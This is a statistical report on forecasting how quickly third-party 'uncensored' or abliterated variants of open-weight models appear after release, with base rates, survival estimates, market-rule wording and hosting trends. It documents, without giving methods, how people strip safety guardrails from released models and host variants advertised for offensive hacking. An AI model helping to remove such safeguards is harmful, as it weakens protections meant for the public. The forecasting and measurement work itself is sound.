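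The dated models are easy to group by size because, apart from Llama 2, which came in several sizes, they have either at most 32 billion parameters or more than 700 billion. A forecast for a 100-billion-parameter model has to fall somewhere between the two groups. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that abliteration gets harder as models get larger, but that people have still stripped large models of their guardrails within days of release. It gives no dates for those cases, so they can't be counted, but they are a reason not to assume that large models take months.

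Popularity probably matters more than size, but it is easier to misuse. A forecaster should judge it by facts available before the release, such as downloads of the previous model in the family, and apply the same rule to fast and slow cases. For example, OLMo 2 32B went about 20 months without a known abliteration. Leaving it out of the popular class would be circular if that long wait were the main evidence that it was unpopular.

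The developer's fame is a poor substitute for such a rule. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the Microsoft Phi models' share of uncensored repositories fell from 3.5% before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. The share for Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. The study suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, but a lack of interest would produce the same fall.

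The obvious date at which to divide the record is November 2025, when Heretic automated abliteration, and the division matters more for neglected models, which probably gained most from the extra producers. Popular small models got variants within two days both before and after that date, so dividing their cases would discard half of them for little benefit.

The choice of class changes the answer considerably. In the next table, "within two days" means by the end of the second calendar day after the release, because most of the dates don't include a time. This window can last almost 72 hours, which matters if a question closes at a fixed time.

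| Reference class | Variant within two days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen models of 27 to 28 billion parameters | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Popular models up to 32 billion | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| All models up to 32 billion, except Llama 2 | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| All dated releases | 6 to 10 of 11 | 55% to 91% |

For a new Qwen model of ordinary size, the second class is the best starting point. It has three times as many cases as the first, and the differences between its extra models and Qwen's don't seem to have affected the interval. For a small model from a developer with no track record, the third class is safer, though six of its seven models were popular.

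### Counting open cases

The share of releases modified within a given period works as a base rate only if somebody has followed every release for the whole period. Often some releases are too recent, or nobody has checked them lately. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to study patient survival, includes each release with no known modified version by counting it as unmodified up to its last check.

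Let F(t) be the chance that a release has an uncensored variant within t days. On each day when variants appear, the forecaster counts the new variants, d, and the releases that were still open and under observation just before, n. The share of those releases that stay open is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these shares together for every such day up to t, and subtracting the result from 1, gives

F(t) = 1 − (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

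In an invented example of twelve releases, seven get a variant by day 1 and two more on day 3. One still has no variant when somebody last checks it on day 5. Another gets its variant on day 7, and the last still has none on day 30.

| Day | Open and under observation (n) | New variants (d) | Share still open | F(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 | 5/12 = 41.7% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 41.7% × 3/5 = 25% | 75% |
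| 5 | 3 | 0 (checks on one release stop) | 25% | 75% |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 25% × 1/2 = 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Two shortcuts give different answers for day 7. Dropping both open cases leaves ten releases, all with variants, and gives 100%. This ignores the release that was still open on day 30, which had no variant by day 7. Counting both open cases as having no variant by day 7 gives 10/12, or 83.3%, but the other release was last observed on day 5. The real share among the twelve is either 83.3% or 91.7%, depending on whether that release had a variant by day 7. The Kaplan–Meier figure is halfway between these two values.

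The method assumes that a release is no less likely to get a variant after its checks stop than other releases that are still being checked and have no recorded variant. That assumption would be wrong if people stopped checking a model because nobody seemed interested in it, and F(t) would then be too high. Checking every release without a recorded variant on the same final date avoids the problem.

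Twelve releases also leave a lot of room for chance. A standard 95% range around the 87.5% runs from about 60% to 99%.

The Kaplan–Meier method requires the date each variant appeared, but for several releases the dated record shows only that a variant existed by a certain date. The simplest remedy is to calculate the share twice, first assuming that each of these variants appeared as late as possible and then as early as possible. This produced the range of 6 to 10 out of 11 above.

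### When every past release got a variant

Even if all twelve releases in a class got a variant in time, a forecast of 100% isn't justified, because a class with a true share of 90% would produce twelve successes in a row more than a quarter of the time. Two old formulas correct for this by adding imaginary cases to the record.

Laplace's rule adds one success and one failure. With s successes in n cases, it gives

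(s + 1)/(n + 2),

which is 13/14, or 92.9%, for twelve out of twelve. It amounts to assuming beforehand that every possible share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The Jeffreys prior adds half a success and half a failure, and gives

(s + ½)/(n + 1),

which is 12.5/13, or 96.2%. It assumes that shares near 0% or 100% are more likely than those in the middle. This suits a class whose members are much alike, since they will tend to succeed or fail together. Laplace's rule is the more cautious choice when the class is a mixture.

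Neither formula gives a very high estimate without many cases. An estimate of 99% requires 98 successes and no failures under Laplace's rule, or 49 under the Jeffreys prior, and the record has far fewer than either. EnGenious wrote that someone always publishes an abliterated version, "usually inside a week", but supported this with one dated release and no count. The record fits "usually inside a week" better than "always", since OLMo 2 32B is an exception to the latter.

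The formulas give a single best estimate, and a lower limit shows how weak the evidence from a short run is. If the true share is p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 5% and solving for p gives the lowest share that is still plausible given the run. This limit is 78% for twelve successes in a row, 61% for six, and 37% for three.

### Choosing a curve

A forecaster may need F(t) for a day on which the record has no information, and a curve can fill the gap. The simplest curve assumes that an open case has the same chance of getting a variant every day:

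F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt),

where λ is the daily rate. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses this curve for a different event, the time that attackers and defenders need to find a substitute for a model its developer has withheld. The average waits there are about a year, and the paper describes the constant rate as a convenient benchmark.

A constant rate fits badly when most variants appear right after release. In the invented example, the twelve releases had ten variants in a combined 55 days of waiting, or about 0.18 a day. At that rate, only 17% of releases would have a variant on day 1, but 58% did. A rate high enough to match day 1 makes the later predictions far too high.

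The rate probably changes over time. Nobody can publish a variant before downloading and editing the model, so the chance of one appearing starts at zero. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that a process with several required steps generally doesn't produce the paper's constant-rate curve.

The rate also falls with time when some models are more likely than others to get a variant, even if no single model's chance changes. Suppose half of all releases have an 80% chance of getting their first variant each day and the other half have a 2% chance. On the first day, 41% of releases get one. After three days, nearly all the releases still without a variant are from the 2% group, and the average chance for the next day is under 3%.

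Competition between producers might add to the early rush, but the evidence for this is weak. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) studied 66,935 derivatives of 805 source models and found that later derivatives received fewer likes on Hugging Face. Each day of delay was associated with about 0.1% fewer likes, which amounts to less than 1% for a week and about a third for a year. The study compared derivatives with equal downloads, so it leaves out any benefit that early ones get from attracting more downloads. On the other hand, older derivatives had had longer to collect likes. The study also covered derivatives of every kind, and makers of uncensored variants may be in more of a hurry.

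Two common curves allow the rate to change. The Weibull curve is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/τ)ᵏ),

where τ sets the time scale, and the rate falls over time if k is below 1. The lognormal curve is

F(t) = Φ((ln t − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ sets the typical wait and σ its spread. Its rate rises from zero and then falls, which matches the steps of the work better.

A third option is to assume that some releases never get a variant. If π is the share that eventually get one, and G(t) is the curve for those releases alone, then F(t) = π × G(t). The table compares the options on the invented example. The constant-rate curve matches the example on day 1, and the other three curves match it on days 1 and 7. The last column assumes that 12.5% of releases never get a variant and that the rest get one at a constant rate.

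| Day | Kaplan–Meier | Constant rate | Weibull | Lognormal | Some never get one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 92.8% | 76.0% | 77.1% | 84.3% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 99.8% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 30 | 87.5% | Nearly 100% | 98.1% | 96.8% | 87.5% |

The Weibull and lognormal curves are almost the same in the first week, and both are close to the actual figure for day 3. They differ from the last column mainly after that. The Weibull curve here puts the chance of a 600-day wait, about as long as OLMo 2 32B's, at less than one in a million, and the lognormal curve puts it at about one in 2,000. Even one such wait among a dozen releases therefore suggests a separate group of neglected models.

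*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found third-party variants for nine of its ten source models, which gives a π of 83% under Laplace's rule and 86% under the Jeffreys prior. Liu and colleagues' sample suggests that many models get no derivatives. They started with the 100 most downloaded source models released in each month of 2024, which should make 1,200, but only 805 had derivatives that qualified for the study. The missing third is only a rough indication, because the sample wasn't limited to chat models and the study left out derivatives with hardly any likes or downloads.

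For a deadline within the first week, choosing between a Weibull and a lognormal curve matters much less than choosing the reference class. With only eleven dated releases, a forecaster can estimate F(t) directly from the counts and use a curve only to fill in values between the observed times.

### Cases that depend on each other

The formulas treat each release as a separate trial, but many releases are modified by the same producers and with the same tools. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the top 20 accounts host 54% of the repositories. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* attributes 45% of its model repositories to ten accounts. Both figures include repackaged copies, so they overstate how concentrated the original work is.

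An unbroken run of successes is less informative when the outcomes depend on each other. If ten releases each have an independent 95% chance of getting a variant in time, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. If one producer handles all ten and has a 95% chance of being active throughout, all ten succeed 95% of the time. The run is then mostly evidence about that producer, and if the producer stops, the next forecasts could all fail together.

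Statisticians often handle this by reducing the number of cases. If n releases fall into groups of m, and ρ measures how closely the outcomes within a group agree (from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely), the effective number of cases is

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Twelve releases in three groups of four, with a within-group correlation ρ of 0.5, count as about 4.8 independent releases. For an unbroken run, Laplace's rule then gives 85%, instead of the 93% it gives for twelve independent releases. ρ is hard to choose because a record without failures can't show whether failures tend to happen together.

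In the dated record, one account made the earliest known variants of Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6-27B. Another producer altered Qwen3-30B-A3B, but Alibaba released that model on the same day as Qwen3-8B. A cautious forecaster could count these four releases as one case, which together with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B makes three cases instead of six. For three out of three, Laplace's rule gives 80% and the Jeffreys prior gives 87.5%. For six out of six, they give 87.5% and 92.9%. Counting the four as one is probably too cautious, because other producers were also active and would have made variants of some of these models if that account had not.

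### Famous cases and old ones

A bigger problem is that the record is biased towards releases that got variants quickly. Adding more cases gathered in the same way wouldn't correct this bias.

A forecaster can at least test how much missing releases would change the base rate. The six popular small models all had variants within two days, so the observed share is 100%. If the record missed one similar model whose variants took longer, the true share would be 86%. With two missing it would be 75%, and with six it would be 50%. Six seems too many, because the producers who altered these models routinely work through new releases, but one or two is quite possible.

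*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* is less affected by this bias, but its nine successes show only that a variant existed by November 2026. For four of the nine, the study found variants online but did not test whether they refused less. Its figures can still serve as a ceiling. If about 85% of models from well-known families ever get a variant, and about 90% of those get it within two days, the chance that a new model from such a family gets one within two days is roughly 0.85 × 0.90, or 77%. This assumes that the study's nine models got variants as quickly as the six in the record, which nobody has checked.

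Older releases raise a different concern, because conditions have changed. NPR reported in May 2026 that Heretic had become more popular on the code-sharing site GitHub since February. Instead of discarding old cases, a forecaster can reduce their weight. With a half-life of 12 months, a release that is a months old counts as

w = (1/2)^(a/12)

of a case. In early December 2026, Qwen3.8-27B counts as 0.81 of a case and OLMo 2 32B as 0.30.

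Weighting the seven small models this way raises the share with a variant within two days from 86% to 91%, because the only slow case is also the oldest. But it reduces the seven cases' total weight to 3.4, so the imaginary failure in Laplace's rule has more influence and the estimate under that rule falls slightly, from 78% to 76%. Weighting would help more in a record with dozens of cases and a clear trend.

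### Base rates from the dated record

The eleven dated releases give these limits for F(t). Anthropic said that variants of GLM-5.3 appeared "within days", which is taken in the 14-day row to mean less than two weeks. That row also assumes that Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro no more than a week before its planned date.

| Time since release | Fewest with a variant | Most with a variant | Limits for F(t) |
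|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 6 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 55% to 91% |
| 7 days | 7 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 64% to 91% |
| 14 days | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 82% to 91% |

The two releases not confirmed to have had a variant within 14 days are OLMo 2 32B, which certainly had no known variant by then, and Llama 2, whose first variant could have appeared at any time in its first six months. The limits cover only the uncertainty in the dates, not chance, dependence or the bias towards famous cases.

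Dividing the releases by size and popularity gives more useful figures. The next table combines the counts with those allowances and rounds to the nearest 5%. The brackets give a plausible range for the long-run share of each kind of release. These ranges are partly judgement, because no formula can correct for slow releases that nobody reported.

| Kind of release | Within 2 days | Within 7 days | Within 30 days |
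|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, up to 32 billion parameters | 85% (60–95%) | 90% (60–95%) | 90% (65–95%) |
| Well-known family, up to 32 billion, popularity unclear | 75% (40–90%) | 75% (45–90%) | 80% (55–95%) |
| Famous, over 700 billion | 50% (10–90%) | 70% (30–95%) | 80% (35–95%) |
| Obscure | No usable figure | No usable figure | No usable figure |

All six popular small models in the record had a variant by every horizon. The 85% is slightly below what Laplace's rule gives for six cases, because the cases share producers and one or two slow releases may be missing from the record. The rise to 90% reflects a judgement that some releases without a variant by the second day will get one later in the week.

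The 50% figure for very large models within two days reflects ignorance, because the record is consistent with all three of its very large models having a variant by then, or none. By day 7, Kimi K3 certainly had one and the other two probably did. All three had one within about two weeks, but that result would not be surprising even if only 40% of very large models got a variant that soon.

OLMo 2 32B is the only dated example of an obscure model, if it counts as obscure. Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 33% from one failure, but a single case is compatible with almost any share. A forecaster asked about an obscure model would learn more from checking ten similar releases for variants than from refining these formulas.

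## How should a forecaster answer a question that closes in days or weeks?

A forecaster should start from the base rate for similar releases, then adjust it for the question's wording, the days that have already passed and the chance that the weights come out late. For a popular small model whose weights are public, about 90% is a reasonable forecast that a variant will appear within a week. If two days then pass without one, the forecast should fall to about a third.

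### Real questions and how they turned out

Neither Metaculus, a site that collects probability forecasts, nor Manifold, where people bet play money, seems to have hosted a question about uncensored variants or other derivatives. The closest thing to a public forecast was in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, where the blogger thezvi asked rhetorically whether anyone seriously thought safety work like OpenAI's would survive two days of the internet trying to remove it. An uncensored gpt-oss-20b did appear within about a day, but thezvi gave no probability that could be scored.

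The closest real questions are about when a developer will release a model. In spring 2026, many people bet on the release date of DeepSeek V4 on Polymarket, a prediction market. PolyPulse's pages on these bets give the implied chance of release by each deadline. Around March 12, *DeepSeek V4 released by March 15?* (2026) showed 3.0%, *DeepSeek V4 released by March 21?* (2026) showed 17.5%, and *DeepSeek V4 released by March 31?* showed 33.5%. *DeepSeek V4 released by April 15?* showed 61.5%, but that price is undated. DeepSeek released a preview version on April 24, after all four deadlines.

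Traders made similar bets on OpenAI's first open-weight model in years. In early April 2025, they put the chance of a release before August at 79% on the Manifold question *When will OpenAI release an open source model?* OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5.

| Event and deadline | Site | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 by March 15, 2026 | Polymarket | About March 12 | 3.0% | No |
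| DeepSeek V4 by March 21, 2026 | Polymarket | About March 12 | 17.5% | No |
| DeepSeek V4 by March 31, 2026 | Polymarket | About March 12 | 33.5% | No |
| DeepSeek V4 by April 15, 2026 | Polymarket | Unknown | 61.5% | No |
| OpenAI open model before June 2025 | Manifold | Early April 2025 | 59% | No |
| OpenAI open model before July 2025 | Manifold | Early April 2025 | 62% | No |
| OpenAI open model before August 2025 | Manifold | Early April 2025 | 79% | No |
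| OpenAI open model before September 2025 | Manifold | Early April 2025 | 87% | Yes |

Traders expected both models too early, though the eight rows concern only two releases and so are weak evidence of a general bias.

Small markets can also give inconsistent prices. In July 2025, Manifold's *What will be true of OpenAI’s open-weight model?* listed related markets that put the chance of OpenAI releasing an open-weight model before September at 88%, but the chance of it releasing weights by the end of the year at only 84%. The year-end figure should be at least as high, because a release before September would satisfy both questions. Shortly before the release, the two figures were still inconsistent, at 97% and 90%.

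A single bettor can move such a market. In Manifold's *Will DeepSeek release V4 in March 2026?*, one trader complained in mid-March that two purchases of 200 units of play money had pushed the price up without any news. Commenters in the first half of that month mentioned prices between 48% and 80%, well above Polymarket's 33.5%. Part of the gap may come from the rules, since Manifold's question counted an announcement alone. Late in the month, Manifold's price was 10%.

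### How wording decides the answer

Polymarket's rules for bets that DeepSeek would release V4 by April 24, reproduced by the trade-tracking site Struct, excluded preview releases that DeepSeek had not positioned as its new flagship. DeepSeek then released V4 as a preview, and Coinlive reported three rounds of dispute over whether it counted. Earlier rules in the same series, shown in Accrue's *DeepSeek V4 released by...?*, did not mention previews. The last trades for April 24 priced "Yes" at 99.9 cents on the dollar, so traders expected the preview to count.

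Polymarket settles such disputes through UMA, a system in which holders of a crypto token vote on the outcome. Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 questions decided this way and found that 36 involved voters with active bets on the result. Every one of those voters sided with their own bet. They were not neutral judges, but this doesn't prove that they voted dishonestly, because people tend to bet on the answer they believe.

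A question about uncensored variants would leave even more room for argument. Suppose someone had asked, "Will an uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B be available by August 15, 2026?" Alibaba published the weights on August 14 at 15:00 UTC, and an abliterated version followed on Saturday, August 15. The answer still depends on the rules:

| Rule | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any repackaged copy counts | Probably yes | Such copies usually appear first |
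| A labelled upload counts, New York time | Yes | The deadline is 37 hours after release, and the upload came after 9 to 33 hours |
| A labelled upload counts, Beijing time | Unclear | The deadline is 25 hours after release |
| The uploader must publish test results | Probably yes | The results have Saturday's date |
| Someone else must test the variant | Probably no | The only reported results are the uploader's |
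| The variant must be packaged for ordinary computers | Probably no | The GGUF copy came on Sunday |

The upload times assume that EnGenious gave the Saturday date in UTC.

A question that requires a test should also set a pass mark. The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that an "abliterated" Nemotron model complied with 35% of unsafe requests. That model would qualify under a rule based on labels, but not under one that required 50% compliance.

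Questions about variants can borrow rules from existing questions about official releases. Manifold's *When will Llama 4 Behemoth weights become publicly available?* (2025) names the accepted download channels, sets the time zone and excludes copies compressed by outsiders. Manifold's *OpenAI releases open-source model exceeding 8B parameters by EOY2026?* requires that people can get the model without manual screening. For variants, that rule would accept the five abliterated OLMo 2 32B models, since Hugging Face approves requests for them automatically. Manifold's *When will Grok 3 weights become publicly available?* uses the earliest time visible on the official page. That rule would work less well for variants, because their repositories may have been private at first.

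The rules also need to cover removal, because Hugging Face took down an abliterated GLM-5.3 in early October 2026. If a variant is removed, "Was a variant available at any time before the deadline?" and "Is one available at the deadline?" can have different answers. A leaderboard question on Accrue stays open if its source goes offline and switches to another source if the first never returns. An alternative source matters more for a deleted repository, since the page may never come back.

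A clearer version of the question could read:

> Will an uncensored variant of Model X be publicly downloadable from Hugging Face at any time before 23:59 UTC on June 18? It must have altered weights, and its page must describe it as uncensored, abliterated or similar. Repackaged copies of the unaltered model do not count. If the repository disappears, an archived copy of its page is enough evidence.

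Forecasters usually have to work with someone else's wording, and the easiest way to clear up an ambiguity is to ask the question's creator. When a trader asked whether a smaller "V4-Lite" would satisfy the March question on Manifold, the creator answered no. If nobody replies, the forecaster can estimate the chance that a doubtful case will count. For example, there might be an 80% chance that a clearly qualifying variant appears and a 12% chance that only a doubtful one does, such as a role-play model. If the judge is equally likely to accept or reject the doubtful one, the forecast is 80% + 0.5 × 12% = 86%.

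The adjustment can be much larger. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussing a question about AI-created songs, gave estimates from about 80% down to 5% depending on the judging criteria. Some questions end without an answer. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model*, asked Metaculus forecasters about four years. The question resolved "No" for 2024 and "Yes" for 2025, but Metaculus annulled it for 2026.

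### Updating when nothing has happened yet

A forecast made on release day goes out of date quickly if no variant appears. F(t) is again the chance of a variant within t days of release. If there is none by day t, the chance of one in the next h days is

(F(t + h) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

The numerator is the share of releases that get their first variant during those h days, and the denominator is the share that still have none on day t. In the invented twelve-release example used to estimate base rates, F(3) was 75% and F(7) was 87.5%. Out of 100 such releases, 25 still have no variant on day 3, and 12.5 of those get one by day 7. A release with no variant on day 3 thus has a 50% chance of getting one by day 7, down from 87.5% on release day.

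The drop is steep because most variants appear early. The same formula hardly changes a forecast whose probability is spread over a longer period. Based on the DeepSeek prices, if March 15 passed without a release, the chance of one by March 31 would fall only from 33.5% to (33.5 − 3) / 97 = 31.4%.

For a popular model of up to 32 billion parameters, the estimated chance of a variant is 85% within two days of release and 90% within seven. If there is no variant after two days, the chance of one by day 7 is 5/15, or about 33%. But both base rates are rounded to the nearest 5%, and with unrounded rates the result could be anywhere from 0% to 57%. For well-known families whose popularity is unclear, the rounded rates are 75% for both periods, so the same calculation gives 0%. This is an effect of rounding and should not be used as a forecast.

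It helps to know why no modified version has appeared yet. If no common software could load the model until day 3, producers effectively started on day 3, and the release-day forecast may still be about right for the days that remain. If the software worked from the start and several prolific producers have skipped the model, the forecast should fall by at least the amount the formula gives.

### Does silence mean that there is no variant?

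A search that finds nothing may simply have missed the variant, especially if its maker left out the source-model tag or uploaded it to another site. If a search has a chance s of finding a variant that exists, the chance that one exists by day t + h, after an empty search on day t, is

(F(t + h) − sF(t)) / (1 − sF(t)).

With the same F(3) and F(7), the chance of a variant by day 7 depends heavily on how good the search was on day 3:

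| Chance that the search finds an existing variant | Chance that one already exists | Chance that one exists by day 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 23% | 62% |
| 60% | 55% | 77% |
| 0% (no search) | 75% | 87.5% |

A forecaster can estimate s by running the same search on past releases known to have variants. Finding nine out of ten suggests that s is near 90%, if the test variants are as new and obscure as the one in question. Old variants are easier to find because other pages link to them.

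The last column is the chance that a variant exists. The chance that the question resolves to "Yes" is slightly different, because whoever settles the question must also find the variant. More people will be looking by the deadline, and anyone who has bet on "Yes" has a reason to report it. But if a variant is so obscure that nobody finds it, the question will probably resolve to "No".

### When the weights are not out yet

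If the developer hasn't published the weights, the forecaster has to combine two uncertain waits. Suppose a question closes in 14 days. There is a 60% chance that the weights come out on day 7, a 20% chance that they come out on day 11, and a 20% chance that they don't come out in time. A release on day 7 leaves producers seven days, and one on day 11 leaves them three. The chance of a variant by the deadline is

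0.6 × 87.5% + 0.2 × 75% + 0.2 × 0% = 67.5%.

The release date is the main uncertainty here. The 20% chance that the model isn't released in time lowers the forecast to 80%, and the time producers need lowers it by another 12.5 points, to 67.5%.

A missed date therefore changes the forecast more than most other news. If day 7 passes without a release, the two remaining possibilities are equally likely, and the forecast falls to 0.5 × 75% = 37.5%.

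Developers have mostly met release dates that were only days away. Krywko (2026) reported on July 23 in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by July 27, and Moonshot did. GLM-5.3's weights arrived by the promised date, and possibly three days early. But Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B several days late.

Vaguer promises deserve much less trust. In August 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote that Grok 3 would be open-source in about six months. In spring 2026, after those six months had passed, traders on Manifold gave a 55% chance of a release between April and June and 38% for July or later. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 but had not published its weights by September 2, when the four traders on Manifold's Behemoth question put 62% on September 2026 or later.

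Market prices can help forecast release dates, but only if the market's rules define "release" the same way the forecaster does. Polymarket's DeepSeek rules accepted an open beta, which people could use without having the weights. Its question about OpenAI, shown on Struct, required the weights to be released. Only a question like the OpenAI one gives a probability that can be used directly in the calculation.

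### Counts, downloads, producers and press coverage

Some questions ask whether a model will have a certain number of variants by a certain date. The best guide is how many variants earlier models in the same family had at the same age, since the growth curves researchers have proposed don't work for the first weeks. The share of earlier models that reached the threshold is more useful than their average count. Suppose the question asks about at least ten variants after two weeks, and five earlier models had 4, 7, 9, 15 and 40 by then. The average is 15, but only two of the five had at least ten.

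Repackaged copies can also determine the outcome of this kind of question. Each original uncensored model has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, so three originals would eventually lead to about ten repositories, including the originals.

A question about a download threshold needs a precisely defined counter. Good Judgment Open's *Will a Google large language model (LLM) be ranked first* (2025) concerns a leaderboard, but it is a good example because it specifies the page, the column and the approximate time of the check. A download question should also specify whether the threshold applies to monthly or all-time downloads.

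A forecaster can make a first estimate by extending the current rate. The abliterated Qwen3.8-27B had 4,285 downloads by Monday, about two days after its upload. To reach 10,000 by Friday, it needed about 1,430 a day, and it had averaged roughly 2,100. The forecaster would still have to guess whether interest would fade. The weekly download histories that Longpre and colleagues published could show how often early rates persist, but they end in August 2025 and are too coarse for a deadline a few days away.

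For a variant from a named producer, the producer's own record matters most. If an account altered seven of the last ten comparable releases within a week, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 8/12, or 67%, that it will do the same for the next one. That probability can't be higher than the chance that anyone releases a variant in that time, and it should be much lower if the account has been inactive recently.

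Press coverage requires a variant, a journalist who notices it and an editor who wants the story. If a variant has a 90% chance of appearing and a listed outlet then has a 30% chance of covering it in time, the forecast is 27%. Few variants get any coverage, so 30% would suit only a famous or unusually dangerous model. Reporters may also cover a claim without a public file, as with Weidmann's claim of 90 minutes for Gemma 4, and the question's rules should specify whether that counts.

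Very specific questions tend to attract few forecasters, which makes the crowd's estimate less useful. Three forecasters answered Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an open-source model that ranks in the top 35* (2025), which required both a release and a leaderboard position. Seven answered Metaculus' *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude*, about when models trained with far more computing power than GPT-4 would be downloadable.

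### Is it worth going from 95% to 99%?

Raising a forecast from 95% to 99% gains little if the event happens and loses a lot if it doesn't. Two common scoring rules measure the gain and loss, and lower scores are better in both. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

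| Score and outcome | Forecast of 95% | Forecast of 99% | Effect of choosing 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, event happens | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | Better by 0.0024 |
| Brier, event doesn't happen | 0.9025 | 0.9801 | Worse by 0.0776 |
| Logarithmic, event happens | 0.051 | 0.010 | Better by 0.041 |
| Logarithmic, event doesn't happen | 2.996 | 4.605 | Worse by 1.609 |

Raising a forecast from 95% to 99% improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 97% under the Brier score, or 97.5% under the logarithmic score. The threshold is high because one failure cancels the gain from about 32 successes under the Brier score and 39 under the logarithmic score.

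Metaculus uses a version of the logarithmic score that gives 0 points for a constant forecast of 50% and 100 for certainty in the right answer. On the Metaculus question *Will OpenAI open-source GPT-3 before 2024?*, the community forecast ended at 1%, the answer was "No", and the community scored 80.4. A constant forecast of 1% would have scored about 98.5. Metaculus averages the score over the life of the question, so the community was probably less certain earlier. A constant 5% would have scored about 92.6. If OpenAI had released GPT-3, the constant 1% would have scored about −564 and the constant 5% about −332.

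Gamblers face the same imbalance. One Polymarket trader paid about $1,000 for "Yes" shares in the April 24 DeepSeek question that would pay $1,001.

Before a variant appears, the record doesn't justify a forecast of 99% for any kind of release, and even 95% is at the top of the plausible range for popular small models. Once someone has uploaded a variant that clearly meets the rules, 98% or 99% can be reasonable, because the remaining risk is that the judge rejects the variant or the site annuls the question.

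### A short checklist

1. Read the full rules and note the platform, time zone, evidence required and treatment of deleted pages. Ask the question's author about anything unclear.
2. Check whether the weights are downloadable now. If they aren't, list the possible release dates and give each a probability.
3. Choose the reference class before looking for reasons to expect this model to be fast or slow.
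4. Search by source-model tag, by name and on the pages of the usual producers. Try the same search on an older model to see how much it misses.
5. Update for the days that have passed, and find out whether missing software explains the wait.
6. Make sure that a later deadline never has a lower probability than an earlier one.
7. Allow for a disputed outcome before going above 95%.
8. Set a time for the next check, ideally the day after the expected release.

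## What could make past intervals a poor guide?

Past intervals could mislead forecasters if websites stop hosting uncensored variants, developers hold back weights, models become harder to alter, or AI agents take over the work of altering them. By early December 2026, hosts had removed a few variants and several developers had delayed releasing their weights, but there was no sign that the first variants of popular models were taking longer to appear after release.

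| Change | Interval it would alter | Direction | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter hosting | Release to first variant on Hugging Face | Longer | Removal of variants that nobody marketed for crime |
| Delayed weights | Announcement to first variant | Longer | Separate dates for the service and the weights |
| Filtered training data | Release to a variant with the dangerous knowledge | Longer | Test scores with and without the filtered material |
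| Refusals that resist editing | Release to a variant that really refuses less | Longer | Labelled variants that fail outside tests |
| New laws | Depends on whom the law binds | Longer | A draft that covers hosts, with a start date |
| Larger models | Release to first variant of the largest model | Longer | No smaller version in the same release |
| AI agents as modifiers | Release to first variant, mainly of neglected models | Shorter | Variants of obscure models within hours |

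### Hosting

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, Stokel-Walker reports. It doesn't ban uncensored models as such, and a model that merely refuses less may not be covered. In early October 2026 the company took down an abliterated GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. In November, another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same maker was still online, and so was one that a different producer described as built for offensive cybersecurity. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and kept others.

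One removal from a site with more than 6,500 such models isn't a new policy. If Hugging Face started removing variants whose makers only called them "abliterated", that would be a much stronger sign of change.

The disappearance of Triangle104, the account that published 936 compressed copies, is even harder to interpret because *Uncensored Open-weight Models* doesn't give the cause. Hugging Face may have removed the account, or the owner may have closed it.

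A variant that is no longer on Hugging Face may still be available elsewhere, as a compressed copy or on the machines of people who downloaded it. But other sites are a weak substitute for Hugging Face when looking for new variants. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* says that alternatives such as ModelScope and Civitai are far less widely used, and that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope.

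A ban on Hugging Face would lengthen the recorded interval more than the true one. Suppose a producer uploads a variant to a small site one day after a model's release, and researchers find it on day 12. The true interval is one day, but a researcher who uses the discovery date would record 12 days. A forecasting question that counts only uploads to Hugging Face would resolve to "No" however quickly the variant appeared elsewhere.

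Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could eventually change the policy, though it hasn't yet. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion, and Huang, then its chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting open-weight models from every developer. Hugging Face could keep that promise and still adopt stricter rules on what other people do to those models.

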